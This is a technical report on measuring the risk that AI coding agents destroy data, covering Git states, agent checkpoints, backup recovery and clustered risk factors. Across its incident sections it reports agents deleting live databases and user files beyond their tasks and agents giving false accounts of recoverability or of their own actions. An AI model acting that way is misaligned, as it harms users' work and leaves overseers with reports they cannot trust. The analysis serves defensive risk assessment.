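Short-lived credentials work best against forgotten keys. GitGuardian retested secrets it had found on public GitHub in 2022, and 64% of those that worked then still worked in January 2026. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that agents hold no long-lived secrets and get a credential for each operation from a separate service. That service has to check what the task requires, because the expiry time makes little difference if the agent can get a credential with full permissions whenever it asks.

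Moving keys into a vault, a secure store for secrets, gives only limited protection. Skverer describes a tool from Astrix that fetches a connector's key from a vault and passes it to the connector as an environment variable. This keeps the key out of the configuration file, but Skverer acknowledges that the tool doesn't limit what the key can do or how long it lasts.

Separate environments can keep live systems out of an agent's reach during ordinary development, whatever the agent does. Replit began to offer separate development and production databases after its agent deleted a live database in 2025. The separation fails if a developer copies a live key into the test environment and the network still allows the connection, so the audit should check both conditions.

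In the four-condition example, cutting the laptops' network path to the live database would reduce the company's E from 0.1 to 0.06. The build servers need their connection, so the company would have to limit what their logins permit. If only a fifth of the working logins on those servers allowed deletion, instead of four-fifths, E would fall to 0.015. With ten attempts a year and half of them getting past review, the company would expect one loss event about every 13 years instead of one every two.

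## Measuring how much work version control does not protect

An agent needs a credential to damage a live database, but it can usually delete files on the developer's laptop without one, so E is close to 1 for local files. Once a destructive command gets past review, the harm depends on whether another copy exists. Most software teams rely on Git for that copy, so M for a permanent loss depends largely on how much of their work Git can restore.

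### What each command destroys

Git's *Reset Demystified* describes three versions of a project's files. The working directory contains the files that people and agents edit. The index, or staging area, contains the version that will go into the next snapshot. The last commit is the most recent snapshot. Git stores the index and all its snapshots in a hidden folder named `.git`, normally inside the project folder.

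A file is modified if its latest changes exist only in the working directory. Running `git add` stages those changes by copying them to the index. Untracked files are ones nobody has added to Git. Ignored files are ones the project's configuration excludes from Git, such as local settings, passwords and test databases.

| State of the work | Hard reset (`git reset --hard`) | Checkout of a named file | Forced clean (`git clean -fd`) | Deletion of the whole folder |
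|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed and pushed to a server | Recoverable | Safe | Safe | Recoverable from the server |
| Committed on this machine only | Recoverable | Safe | Safe | Lost |
| Staged | Contents may survive | Safe unless the command names a commit | Safe | Lost |
| Modified | Lost | Lost | Safe | Lost |
| Untracked | Usually safe | Safe | Lost | Lost |
| Ignored | Usually safe | Safe | Lost if the agent adds `-x` | Lost |
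| In a folder with no repository | Command fails | Command fails | Command fails | Lost |

A hard reset replaces the working files with a chosen snapshot without checking for changes. It can also move a branch back to an older commit, which appears to delete the newer ones. Those commits are still in `.git`, and developers can find them with the reflog, a local record of where the branch has pointed. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* shows how to restore them. According to iagodantasf's *Reflog and recovery (git reflog)*, reflog entries expire after 90 days by default, or 30 if no branch leads to the commit any more.

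Staged work has a small chance of surviving a hard reset. Git saves a file's contents when someone stages it, and a checking tool, `git fsck`, can list saved contents that nothing refers to. These contents have no file names, and Git eventually deletes them. Git does not save a copy of unstaged changes.

When a developer uses `git checkout` to switch branches, Git checks for changed files and won't overwrite them, but when the command names a file, Git overwrites that file without checking. A saved rule that lets an agent run any `git checkout` command therefore permits both. By default, `git clean` refuses to delete anything unless the user adds `-f`, according to its manual (Git, 2026), but an agent can add that flag as easily as a person can.

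If an agent deletes individual files and leaves `.git` alone, the developer can restore whatever was committed or staged. Deleting the whole project folder, including `.git`, also removes every unpushed commit and the reflog, which exists only on that machine.

### Sampling the state of the repository

A company needs to measure both the probability that a session holds unprotected work and the amount of that work. Unprotected work is any wanted file or change that Git could not restore after a given command. The company can measure the amount in lines or in hours needed to redo the work. The probability alone is not enough, because a session with one stray note counts the same as a session with a week of uncommitted code.

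Both depend on the command, because unpushed commits are safe from a reset but not from the deletion of the folder. A hook of the kind that records permission modes can collect the data:

1. At the start of each session, record whether the folder is in a repository, how many files are in each state, how many lines have changed since the last commit, when that commit was made and how many commits nobody has pushed.
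2. Just before any command that could delete or overwrite files, record the same facts for every folder the command would affect, after following any links to their real locations.
3. Have a person review a sample of those commands and mark the ones the user didn't want.
4. For each snapshot, work out what a reset, a clean and a deletion would have destroyed.

Plain `git status` omits ignored files and shows a new folder as a single entry, so the hook should use the options that list both in full. The hook will also miss some destructive commands, because an agent can delete files from inside a script with a harmless name. Extra snapshots at random times provide a baseline for the commands it misses.

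The second step is necessary because a session that starts with everything committed can have hundreds of uncommitted lines an hour later. Which files Git tracks can also change suddenly. In *claude code ate my repo*, spikelab describes noticing that Git had stopped tracking 876 files, containing 181,122 lines, and that only seven files remained in the repository. The files were still on disk and the commit history was intact. A snapshot from the start of that session would have missed the change, while a later count of untracked files would have overstated how much work was at risk, because earlier commits still contained much of it. The hook should therefore check whether an untracked file matches a version in the history.

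Some sessions start with uncommitted changes that a previous agent left behind. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests agents in this situation and allows them to discard the changes and start again. On a real project, discarding the changes would be a destructive attempt if the user wanted to keep them.

Here is a hypothetical result from 200 snapshots taken just before risky commands:

| Command | Snapshots in which it would destroy unprotected work | Share of destructive attempts |
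|---|---|---|
| Hard reset | 50% | 30% |
| Forced clean | 40% | 10% |
| Deletion of the project folder | 90% | 60% |

If no other backup exists, M is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.73. If only 35% of the same sessions had uncommitted changes when they started, an analyst who used that figure as M would underestimate the harm by about half, because 35% omits work done during the session and unpushed commits.

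### How old uncommitted work is

The time since the last commit is a convenient measure of how much work is at risk, and a company can estimate it from its commit history without installing anything. If a team commits every four hours on average, the work at risk at any moment averages two hours if the intervals are equal, and more if they vary.

Let T be the interval between commits, and suppose that people work steadily throughout. A random moment is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one, in proportion to its length. Within an interval of length T, the average age of the uncommitted work is T/2. Weighting each T/2 by the interval's share of total time gives the sum of all the T² divided by twice the sum of all the T, or:

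Mean age = E[T²] ÷ (2 × E[T])

E[ ] is the usual notation for an average and has nothing to do with the enabling condition E.

If intervals alternate between one hour and seven, E[T] is 4 and E[T²] is (1 + 49) ÷ 2 = 25. The mean age is 25 ÷ 8, or about 3.1 hours. The seven-hour intervals take up seven-eighths of the time, and the mean age during them is 3.5 hours.

Long gaps between commits raise the mean age most, because they take up more of the time and let more work build up. An extra commit halfway through each seven-hour interval would reduce the mean age from 3.1 hours to 1.6, while the same number of extra commits halfway through the one-hour intervals would hardly change it. A team that wants to reduce its exposure should therefore look for its longest stretches without a commit, since its average number of commits per day is a poor guide to them.

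Real intervals vary far more than this. *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects* (Kolassa, Riehle and Salim, 2014) analysed 8.7 million commits from a database dated March 2008. Half of all intervals between one person's commits were shorter than 1.7 hours, and 45% were under an hour, but the mean was 3.2 days. One interval in twenty lasted more than 9.4 days. These figures imply that the longest 5% of intervals took up at least a third of the total time, and that at a random moment the last commit was, on average, more than five days old.

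Five days is much too high as an estimate of uncommitted work, since those intervals include nights, holidays and months when a volunteer did nothing. Many developers presumably committed everything before they stopped. A company using the formula should count only working time when changes were waiting to be committed.

The longest gaps between commits also make small samples unreliable. *Dynamics of Open-Source Software Developer's Commit Behavior* (2013) found that the gaps in projects using Subversion, an older version control system, roughly followed a power law, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. A week of data may contain none of the long gaps, which would make the estimated mean age too low.

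Attempts may not happen at random moments either. Baumann and colleagues found that an agent's last tool calls in a turn are most often Git commands, such as committing or pushing. If an agent tends to tidy up just before it commits, its mistakes will happen when the most uncommitted work has built up. In the example, the average loss would then be the full four hours.

### What agents have changed

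There seems to be no published figure for how often agent sessions contain uncommitted work, or for how long that work has gone uncommitted. The nearest evidence is on commit size. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 6,541 commits by coding agents in 268 repositories. The median commit changed one file, and the mean was about four. However, *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) describes agents trying several fixes, editing many files and adding tests before they return a finished change. An agent that makes only small commits could still accumulate a lot of uncommitted work if it makes them all at the end.

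Baumann and colleagues' data could help fill this gap because their logging tool links sessions to commits. But if a user abandons everything an agent produced, nobody commits the log and the dataset omits the session. Sessions in which an agent destroyed work before anyone saved it are especially likely to be missing. Incident reports have the opposite bias, so the share of reported losses that involve uncommitted work can't provide the figure either.

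The number of unsaved lines tends to overstate the amount at stake when an agent wrote them. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, users kept about 65% of the code that remained after the agent finished revising it, and replaced or deleted the rest before committing. A developer whose session log survives could also try to rebuild some of the lost code by replaying each recorded edit in order, as the researchers did to reconstruct agents' changes. Edits that a person typed leave no such record, so the hook should count them separately if it can.

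### What agents' own checkpoints cover

Many coding agents copy files as they work so that users can undo a mistake without Git. Claude Code saves these copies in a checkpoint before each user prompt, according to Anthropic's documentation. It keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. If an agent works all night on a single prompt, the only checkpoint for that work is from before it began.

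If Claude Code overwrites an uncommitted file with its editing tool, which is a common kind of damage, the user can normally restore the earlier version from a checkpoint. Checkpoints partly make up for the lack of automatic review of such edits in auto mode, because they lower M, although L is still 1.

Checkpoints don't cover changes that the agent makes through shell commands, which include most ways of deleting something. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*, the manual for another coding agent, describes the same limitation and gives `rm` as an example. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, for developers who build their own agents, describes checkpoints that cover only changes made with three editing tools. In Baumann and colleagues' data, editing and writing tools accounted for about 16% of tool calls and shell commands for more than 45%, though many of those commands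 would not have changed any files.

Claude Code also usually can't rewind edits made by sub-agents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of a job. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent used at least one sub-agent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. Claude Code normally misses changes made by hand or by another session, unless they affect the same files as the current session, and it skips linked files when it restores a checkpoint. Kiro's checkpoints don't cover files outside the working directory, and they disappear when the session ends.

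An undo command can destroy work. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user of the coding agent Aider who ran its undo command to reverse a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted changes. In another agent, Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

Working on a separate copy avoids some of these problems. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes an assistant that copies the user's uncommitted changes into a second working directory and commits them there before it starts. It then edits only that copy. If the folder isn't in a repository, or the repository has no commits yet, the assistant works directly on the original files, which Git can't restore.

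*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, a file system that doesn't depend on Git. It holds back every change until the user accepts it, including changes made by the shell commands that ordinary checkpoints miss. In a small test by the system's designers, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

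In auto mode, Anthropic tries to prevent the loss by giving the classifier the repository's current Git status before a hard reset or similar command. This should reduce L for those commands, though the company hasn't reported by how much. It doesn't help in bypass mode, and Git status doesn't cover files outside a repository.

### A linked folder and 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later deleted the post, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the story as an allegation.

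The agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent completed most of its tasks, but one required it to rebuild a testing environment. That environment contained junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one. The deletion followed the junctions into the live files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* ("A Claude Code AI agent reportedly deleted in only 103 seconds"), from the French site Developpez.com, attributes the deletion to a faulty clean-up script the agent had written.

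The deletion also damaged the project's Git data so badly that the developer couldn't recover the file history. Committing more often would not have helped, because the same script could damage the commits. Other Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup. A copy on a server would have preserved everything up to the last push.

An analyst who sampled this session could easily have set M too low, because the command appeared to target a test folder that the agent was supposed to replace, and a status check there might have found nothing worth keeping. The sampling procedure therefore follows links before it records what is at stake. Claude Code's checkpoints would not have covered deletions by a script, and the check before a hard reset might not have run, since the script could delete the files without a Git command.

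The number of files is a poor measure of the loss. A software project can contain thousands of library files that anyone can download again, alongside a few dozen that took months to write. The hook should therefore record lines of original work as well as the number of files.

### People who don't use version control

Agents that run on a user's own computer also analyse data, produce documents and organise files for people who have never used Git. For most of these people's folders, the probability that version control can't restore a deleted file is 1, so M depends entirely on whether they have another backup.

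Developers also have folders that version control does not protect. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a home directory for a temporary backup. People rarely keep a whole home directory in a repository. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that 42% of the incidents and exploits it examined affected something outside the project, and 14% affected users' own files, including personal documents stored in iCloud. Checking only the project's repository would miss these losses.

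The number of people in this position is probably growing. Anthropic first introduced auto mode for programmers, and in late October 2026 it began making it the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. The classifier still reviews risky actions, but users of these apps are less likely than programmers to have a repository to restore their work from when it misses one.

More work is at risk when a project has no commits or backups, because a deletion can destroy everything done since the project began. On a support forum for Antigravity, Google's coding tool, Saw_Moe reported that an agent's shell command had deleted a web application's entire folder, including all the source code. A reply recommended always using Git with agents.

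Git is a reasonable way to protect notes, data tables and other text. It is less suitable for video or large design files, because the repository keeps every committed version and grows quickly. Scheduled backups are better for such files, and the formula for mean age still works if T is the interval between successful backups. If backups run every 24 hours and all succeed, the newest one is 12 hours old on average. If every second backup fails, that average rises to 24 hours, and a user who checks only the schedule won't notice.

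## Measuring whether lost data can be recovered

Live databases and most personal documents are outside version control. When an agent deletes them, M depends on other copies, such as scheduled backups, a cloud provider's snapshots, or old versions kept by a file-sharing service. Most companies know whether they pay for backups, but fewer will have checked whether those backups survive when an agent with a powerful credential deletes the original.

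### Four conditions for recovery

Someone can recover the data only if:

1. a copy exists;
2. the agent did not delete or damage the copy as well;
3. the copy is recent enough to be useful, and older than the damage;
4. the copy restores.

Here are hypothetical figures for the company with one loss event every two years. As with credentials, each figure is a share of the cases that met the conditions above it.

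| Condition | Share of loss events |
|---|---|
| A copy exists | 0.95 |
| It survives the deletion | 0.90 |
| It is recent enough | 0.95 |
| It restores | 0.98 |
| All four (the product) | 0.80 |

M is 1 − 0.80 = 0.2, the value in the earlier example. This means 20% of the losses are permanent, even though no single condition fails more than 10% of the time.

The second condition makes agents more dangerous to backups than failing disks are. A disk that fails in one building doesn't affect a copy in another, but an agent that can delete a database may be able to delete its backups with the same credential, or even in the same request, as happened to PocketOS. A company that estimates M from its record of recovering from hardware faults will probably underestimate it.

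In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost access to all the nightly backups of DataTalks.Club, a site for data courses. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev published as alexeyondata, describes how Claude Code deleted the systems behind the site. Grigorev managed the site with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists everything it controls in a "state file". That file was on an old computer, so Terraform on the new one had no record of the site and began to build a second copy of it.

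Grigorev stopped the build, asked the agent to remove the duplicates, and gave it an archive of the old Terraform folder for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and then ran `terraform destroy`. The old file listed the live site, so the command deleted that site's network, servers and database, including two and a half years of students' coursework. It also deleted the database's snapshots.

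Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to the cloud bill. The support team found a snapshot that customers could not see and restored it about a day after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also credits AWS support with helping to restore the data. Nobody could have counted on this recovery beforehand, and the same is true of Railway's recovery of PocketOS's data.

Grigorev has since added backups that Terraform doesn't manage, so `terraform destroy` shouldn't delete them. Some are in S3, AWS's file storage service, which he
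 has set to keep earlier versions of deleted files. Grigorev also switched on deletion protection for the database, but concedes that anyone can switch it off from the command line, as an agent with an administrator's key presumably could. A copy in a separate account that the agent can't log in to is safer.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the recovery to Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

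Dropbox is mainly for keeping the same files on several devices, so deleting a file on one device normally deletes it on all of them. People who think of a synced folder as their backup are relying on its history of old versions, which Dropbox keeps for a limited time. An agent logged in to the Dropbox account, perhaps through the user's browser, might be able to erase that history too.

A company can test the second condition safely with a throwaway database. The analyst creates one with the same backup settings as the live database, waits for a backup to run, deletes the database with the kind of credential an agent would hold, and checks whether the backup still exists. The analyst should then check whether that credential also permits deleting the backup directly, because an agent that is tidying up may delete both the database and the backup.

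A copy can also be too new to meet the third condition. If an agent overwrites a file with rubbish and nobody notices, the next backup will contain the rubbish. A company that keeps backups for seven days and discovers the damage on the tenth day has only damaged copies. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of reported file damage, found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where this was clear, and only later in 10%. Deleted code can be especially hard to notice if the errors it was causing disappear with it.

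### Recovery point, recovery time and the endpoint

Restoring data returns it to an earlier moment, called the recovery point. Changes made after that point are lost unless someone can rebuild them. The recovery time is how long it takes before people can use the data again. Companies often set a target for each.

A partial recovery brings back only some of the wanted data. The copy can be old, or it can have never covered everything, as when a database backup omits customers' uploaded pictures. Whether a partial recovery counts as harm depends on the endpoint.

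Suppose a company backs up a database every night at 2 a.m., a restore takes six hours, and the backup always works. If agents are equally likely to delete the database at any hour, M is:

| Endpoint | M |
|---|---|
| Permanent loss of the whole database | 0 |
| Permanent loss of more than 12 hours of changes | 0.5 |
| Permanent loss of any changes | About 1 |
| Outage of more than four hours | 1 |
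| Outage of more than a day | 0 |

The second row assumes the newest backup is equally likely to be any age up to 24 hours. If agents work only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., the backup is between 7 and 15 hours old when they delete something, and M falls to 0.375. Hourly backups would reduce M to 0 in that row but wouldn't shorten the outage. A faster restore would shorten the outage but leave M unchanged.

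The DataTalks.Club recovery is hard to classify for the same reason. AWS made a snapshot at about 2 a.m. and the agent deleted the database at about 11 p.m., so a restore from that snapshot could have lost 21 hours of homework. Grigorev reports that everything came back, including more than 1.9 million rows in the table of students' answers. The outage lasted 23 or 24 hours, depending on which time in the post is right, so it would probably fall just short of an endpoint defined as "an outage of more than a day".

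In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 had to postpone the second season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige* to 2027 because the finished edit was deleted a month before the premiere. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the backup failed but the raw footage survived. The recovery point was therefore the unedited project, and editors have to cut the season again. M was 0 for permanent loss of the footage and 1 for loss of the edit, which had taken hundreds of days of work.

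Tom's Hardware reported that an unsupervised agent had wiped this season, but the agent may never have existed. The story began in the newspaper Aftonbladet, which claimed that the production company had let an AI agent into the server (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, "TV4 postpones premiere"). TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown at the time, and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the AI claims as disputed. After investigating, TV4 concluded that a person had deleted the edit by mistake, with no AI involved. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* also reports the denial.

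A named executive and an investigation support TV4's version, while Aftonbladet relied on unnamed sources. Unless better evidence appears, analysts should leave the case out of any count of agents' destructive attempts. It is still relevant to M, since the backup would have been just as useless if an agent had deleted the edit.

### Backups that break unnoticed

Reliability engineers have a formula for latent failures, such as a backup job that stopped when a password expired or a disk filled up.

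Let λ be the average number of times a year that the backup breaks, and τ the time in years between restore tests. Suppose that each test finds any fault and that someone repairs it at once. Just after a test, the chance that the backup is broken is zero. After a time t, it is about λt, and just before the next test it is about λτ. The chance rises in a nearly straight line, so its average is half the final value:

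Average unavailability ≈ λτ ÷ 2

A backup that breaks once every two years has a failure rate λ of 0.5 per year. It is unavailable about 25% of the time if tested yearly (0.5 × 1 ÷ 2) and about 2% of the time if tested monthly (0.5 × (1/12) ÷ 2).

The approximation is accurate only when λτ is small. It counts breakages as if a broken backup could break again before anyone repaired it, so it overstates the average when tests are rare. If breakages happen at a constant rate, the exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) ÷ (λτ).

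| Time between restore tests | λτ ÷ 2 | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| One month | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Three months | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| One year | 25% | 21% |
| Five years | 125% | 63% |

As a rule of thumb, the approximation is within about 10% of the exact value when λτ is below 0.3. The yearly figure is slightly outside this range, and the five-year figure is impossible.

The formula also assumes that tests catch every fault and that repairs take no time. If a repair takes a week, it adds λ × (1/52), or about one percentage point, to the average unavailability. An incomplete test matters more. Suppose a monthly check confirms only that the backup job ran, which catches half of all faults, and the rest stay hidden until a full restore once a year. The average unavailability is then half of 2.1% plus half of 25%, or about 13.5%, compared with the 2% a manager would expect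 if they knew only that the company tested its backups monthly.

A company with many databases can estimate λ from its own tests. If it tests 20 backups every month for a year and finds a new fault on ten occasions, λ is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 faults per backup per year. With only ten faults, the true rate could be from about 0.24 to 0.92. A company with one database and a year of successful tests knows much less, since a backup that breaks once every two years on average will have no faults in most years.

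A useful test restores the data to a separate machine, compares it with the live data, and checks that the application can use it. Timing the test also shows how long recovery takes, at least on a calm day when the right people are available.

Grigorev now runs such a test every day. At about 3 a.m., an automated job creates a new database from that night's backup and counts the rows in one table to check that the database works. Creating the database takes 20 to 30 minutes. The job then stops the new database, keeps it as a spare, and deletes the previous day's. A row count can miss some faults, such as old or damaged data in another table, but the job would quickly detect that backups had stopped.

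Restore tests don't measure the second condition. Even if every restore test before February 26 had succeeded, the agent would still have deleted the snapshots along with the database. Grigorev's spare copy helps because the job creates it outside Terraform.

The four-condition table can help a company decide what to fix first. The 0.98 in its last condition corresponds to monthly tests. With yearly tests, that figure would fall to 0.79 and M would rise from 0.2 to 0.36. Daily tests would only reduce M to 0.19, while putting every backup out of the agents' reach would reduce it to about 0.12.

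### Checking what the agent claims

After an agent has deleted something, its user will often ask it whether the data is recoverable. The answer is poor evidence.

When Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin lost records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. In a post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent said it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

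According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data manually, which may mean only that a person had to start the rollback. The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying the company had backups and a one-click restore for a whole project. The incident should be recorded as a loss followed by a recovery, but an analyst who relied on the agent's account would have recorded a permanent loss.

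According to Replit's documentation, its checkpoints now include the database's contents and structure as well as the project's files. Restoring them together is convenient, but it may undo good changes the user made after the checkpoint.

Agents also understate data loss. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what happened. In one report, Claude Code deleted a user's unstaged files, presented old files as the recovered ones, and then deleted everything again.

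Copies made by the agent also need checking. In another report, Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office tasks, copied a set of legal documents and then deleted the originals. The originals were iCloud placeholders, which stand in for files stored online, and the copies were empty. The user lost 110 documents, and an inventory that checked only whether copies existed would have counted all of them as recoverable.

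### What public reports say about recovery

Two studies have counted the outcomes of recoveries described in public reports. Both help identify what goes wrong, but neither provides a value of M.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a paper presented at a computer systems conference in 2026, draws on 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, the public threads where users report software faults. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, and 11 other products for the remainder. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

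The researchers classified 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their definitions, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

The recovery figures cover only the incidents and exploits whose outcome was clear. If these were typical of all losses, M would be 0.23 for total loss, 0.40 if partial loss also counts, and 0.69 if damage that took substantial effort to repair counts too. The other 31% of these cases were easy to repair.

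The reports also mix different kinds of damage. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the incidents and exploits, and the researchers note that nobody can make a leaked credential secret again. If leaks were also 17% of the cases with a clear outcome, and every leak was counted as unrecoverable, only about 28% of the deletions and overwrites would have been permanent. An analyst estimating M for deletions needs that lower figure or, preferably, a count that excludes leaks.

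The other study, by Hapuarachchi, graded public evidence on 50 agent systems up to November 9, 2026. Twelve of these were research prototypes, for which there were no reports of real use. For the other 38, the study found 128 reports of someone using a recovery mechanism on real work:

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 19 | 15% |
| Partly recovered | 54 | 42% |
| Failed | 45 | 35% |
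| Unclear | 10 | 8% |

"Recovery" here covers more than restoring deleted data. The mechanisms include retrying a failed step, resuming a crashed session, human approval and sandboxes. In one failure, a user of Google's Gemini CLI chose "allow always" for a stuck installation, and the agent then deleted their home folders. In the formula, this is a failure of review and belongs in L. A session that resumes without its old settings may count as a partial recovery even if no data is missing.

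Rollback is the closest match to M, and only one of its 15 reports describes a full recovery. Resuming from a checkpoint also led to a full recovery in only one of 27 reports. Logs had the best results, with seven full recoveries and no failures in 25 reports, because a record of what the agent had done helped people diagnose and repair the damage. This is another reason to keep the session logs where the agent can't delete them.

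The study also records only one outcome for each combination of system and mechanism, so the 128 reports don't include every recovery that users described, and a product with millions of users has no more weight than an obscure one. Two AI models coded the evidence separately. In 35 cases, they agreed that someone had used a mechanism but disagreed about the outcome. Other models settled the disagreements, and Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

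Permanent losses are probably overrepresented in both samples. Of Hapuarachchi's 128 outcomes, 98 are documented only in GitHub issues, which people write when something has broken. If people were six times as likely to report a permanent loss as a recovered one, and 10% of losses were actually permanent, 40% of reported losses would be permanent.

Timing adds to the exaggeration because people tend to write about a deletion while the data is still missing, and some never add that it was recovered. The OECD's entry on PocketOS, for example, omits the recovery.

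Users can't report damage they haven't noticed, and companies may keep embarrassing losses private. These omissions could offset part of the bias, but easy recoveries are probably far more common than unnoticed or concealed losses.

A company that wants its own figure should record every loss event, including trivial ones, and follow each until someone has restored the data or given up. For each event, it should note which of the four conditions failed, how much work was missing and how long recovery took. Loss events will be rare in most companies, so restore tests and the throwaway-database test will supply most of the evidence for M.

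### Damage that a backup can't undo

Backups restore data to an earlier state, but they can't retrieve what other people or systems have already received. If an agent publishes a password, the owner can cancel it to prevent further use, but can't retrieve anything a thief has already copied. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong customer, restoring the mailbox doesn't remove the customer's copy. For these endpoints M is usually close to 1, so a company has to rely on reducing E and L. For this reason YoloFS, the file system that holds an agent's changes for later review, asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file.

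A company can roughly reverse some actions in outside services, for example by refunding a mistaken charge or canceling a wrong order. Software engineers call this compensation. Hapuarachchi found that six of the 12 research prototypes described some form of it and three had tested it. None of the 38 systems in practical use offered it for agents' actions in outside services, though two of them, Langflow and Letta, could clean up their own changes when a later step failed.

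Even a complete restore can leave work of this kind. If a shop restores its database from a 2 a.m. backup, it loses the record of the morning's orders, but the customers' cards have still been charged. Staff then have to match payments to orders by hand, as PocketOS did with its bookings. An analyst whose endpoint includes repair work should count those hours.

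## Why risky conditions cluster and averages mislead

Suppose a company has measured how often its agents run without review, how often they can reach production and how often the data has no usable backup. The product of these three averages equals the probability that all three conditions hold in the same session (the joint probability) only if the conditions are independent. If sessions that lack one protection tend to lack the others too, the product will be too low, sometimes by a large factor.

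### A company with two kinds of session

In this hypothetical company, a tenth of the sessions come from a few teams with loose habits:

| | Share of sessions | No review | Production reach | No usable backup | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose teams | 10% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Everyone else | 90% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Whole company | 100% | 0.26 | 0.105 | 0.14 | 0.0249 |

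The conditions are independent within each group, so multiplying across the first two rows is correct. The joint probability for the whole company is the weighted average of the last column, 0.1 × 0.24 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0249. Multiplying the company's averages gives 0.26 × 0.105 × 0.14 = 0.0038, which is about 6.5 times too low. The loose teams account for 96% of the correct probability.

If the company has ten destructive attempts a year, spread evenly over its sessions, it should expect a permanent loss about every four years. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate of one every 26 years.

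The product is wrong because each later factor has to be conditional on the earlier ones. Among sessions with no review, 21.9% have production reach, about twice the company average. Among sessions with no review and production reach, 43.7% have no usable backup, about three times the average. Using these conditional figures gives the right answer: 0.26 × 0.219 × 0.437 = 0.0249.

A manager who saw only the averages could easily spend money in the wrong place. Halving the share of unreviewed sessions among everyone except the loose teams would lower the company-wide average by a third, from 0.26 to 0.17, but would lower the joint probability by less than 2%. Cutting the loose teams' production reach from 0.6 to 0.05 would lower the joint probability by 88%.

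Destructive attempts can cluster too. If the loose teams run long, busy sessions and make 30% of the attempts, the probability that an attempt meets all three conditions rises to 0.073. The company should then expect about three permanent losses every four years.

### What the averages can establish

A company that has only the averages can still put limits on the joint probability. These are called the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n conditions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

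max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint probability ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The upper limit on the joint probability is the smallest average, because three conditions can't coincide more often than the rarest of them occurs. The lower limit is above zero only if the averages add up to more than 2, because only then do all three conditions have to overlap. Here they add up to 0.505, so the joint probability could be anything from 0 to 0.105. With ten attempts a year, that means between zero and about one permanent loss a year.

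The product, 0.0038, is near the bottom of this range. A company that uses it can overstate the joint probability by at most 0.0038 but understate it by as much as 0.101.

The range is much narrower when one of the conditions nearly always holds. Suppose 90% of dangerous commands get past review, roughly the figure for a company that relies on manual approval, and the agent has a working credential in 30% of attempts. Then between 20% (0.9 + 0.3 − 1) and 30% of attempts meet both conditions. Assuming independence gives 27%, which is off by at most 7 percentage points. Clustering therefore matters most to companies whose protections usually work.

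Counting how often even one pair of conditions occurs together helps narrow the estimate for all three. In the two-group company, 5.7% of sessions have both no review and production reach, which lowers the upper limit on the share of sessions with all three conditions from 10.5% to 5.7%.

For two conditions, A and B, there is also an exact formula for the error:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

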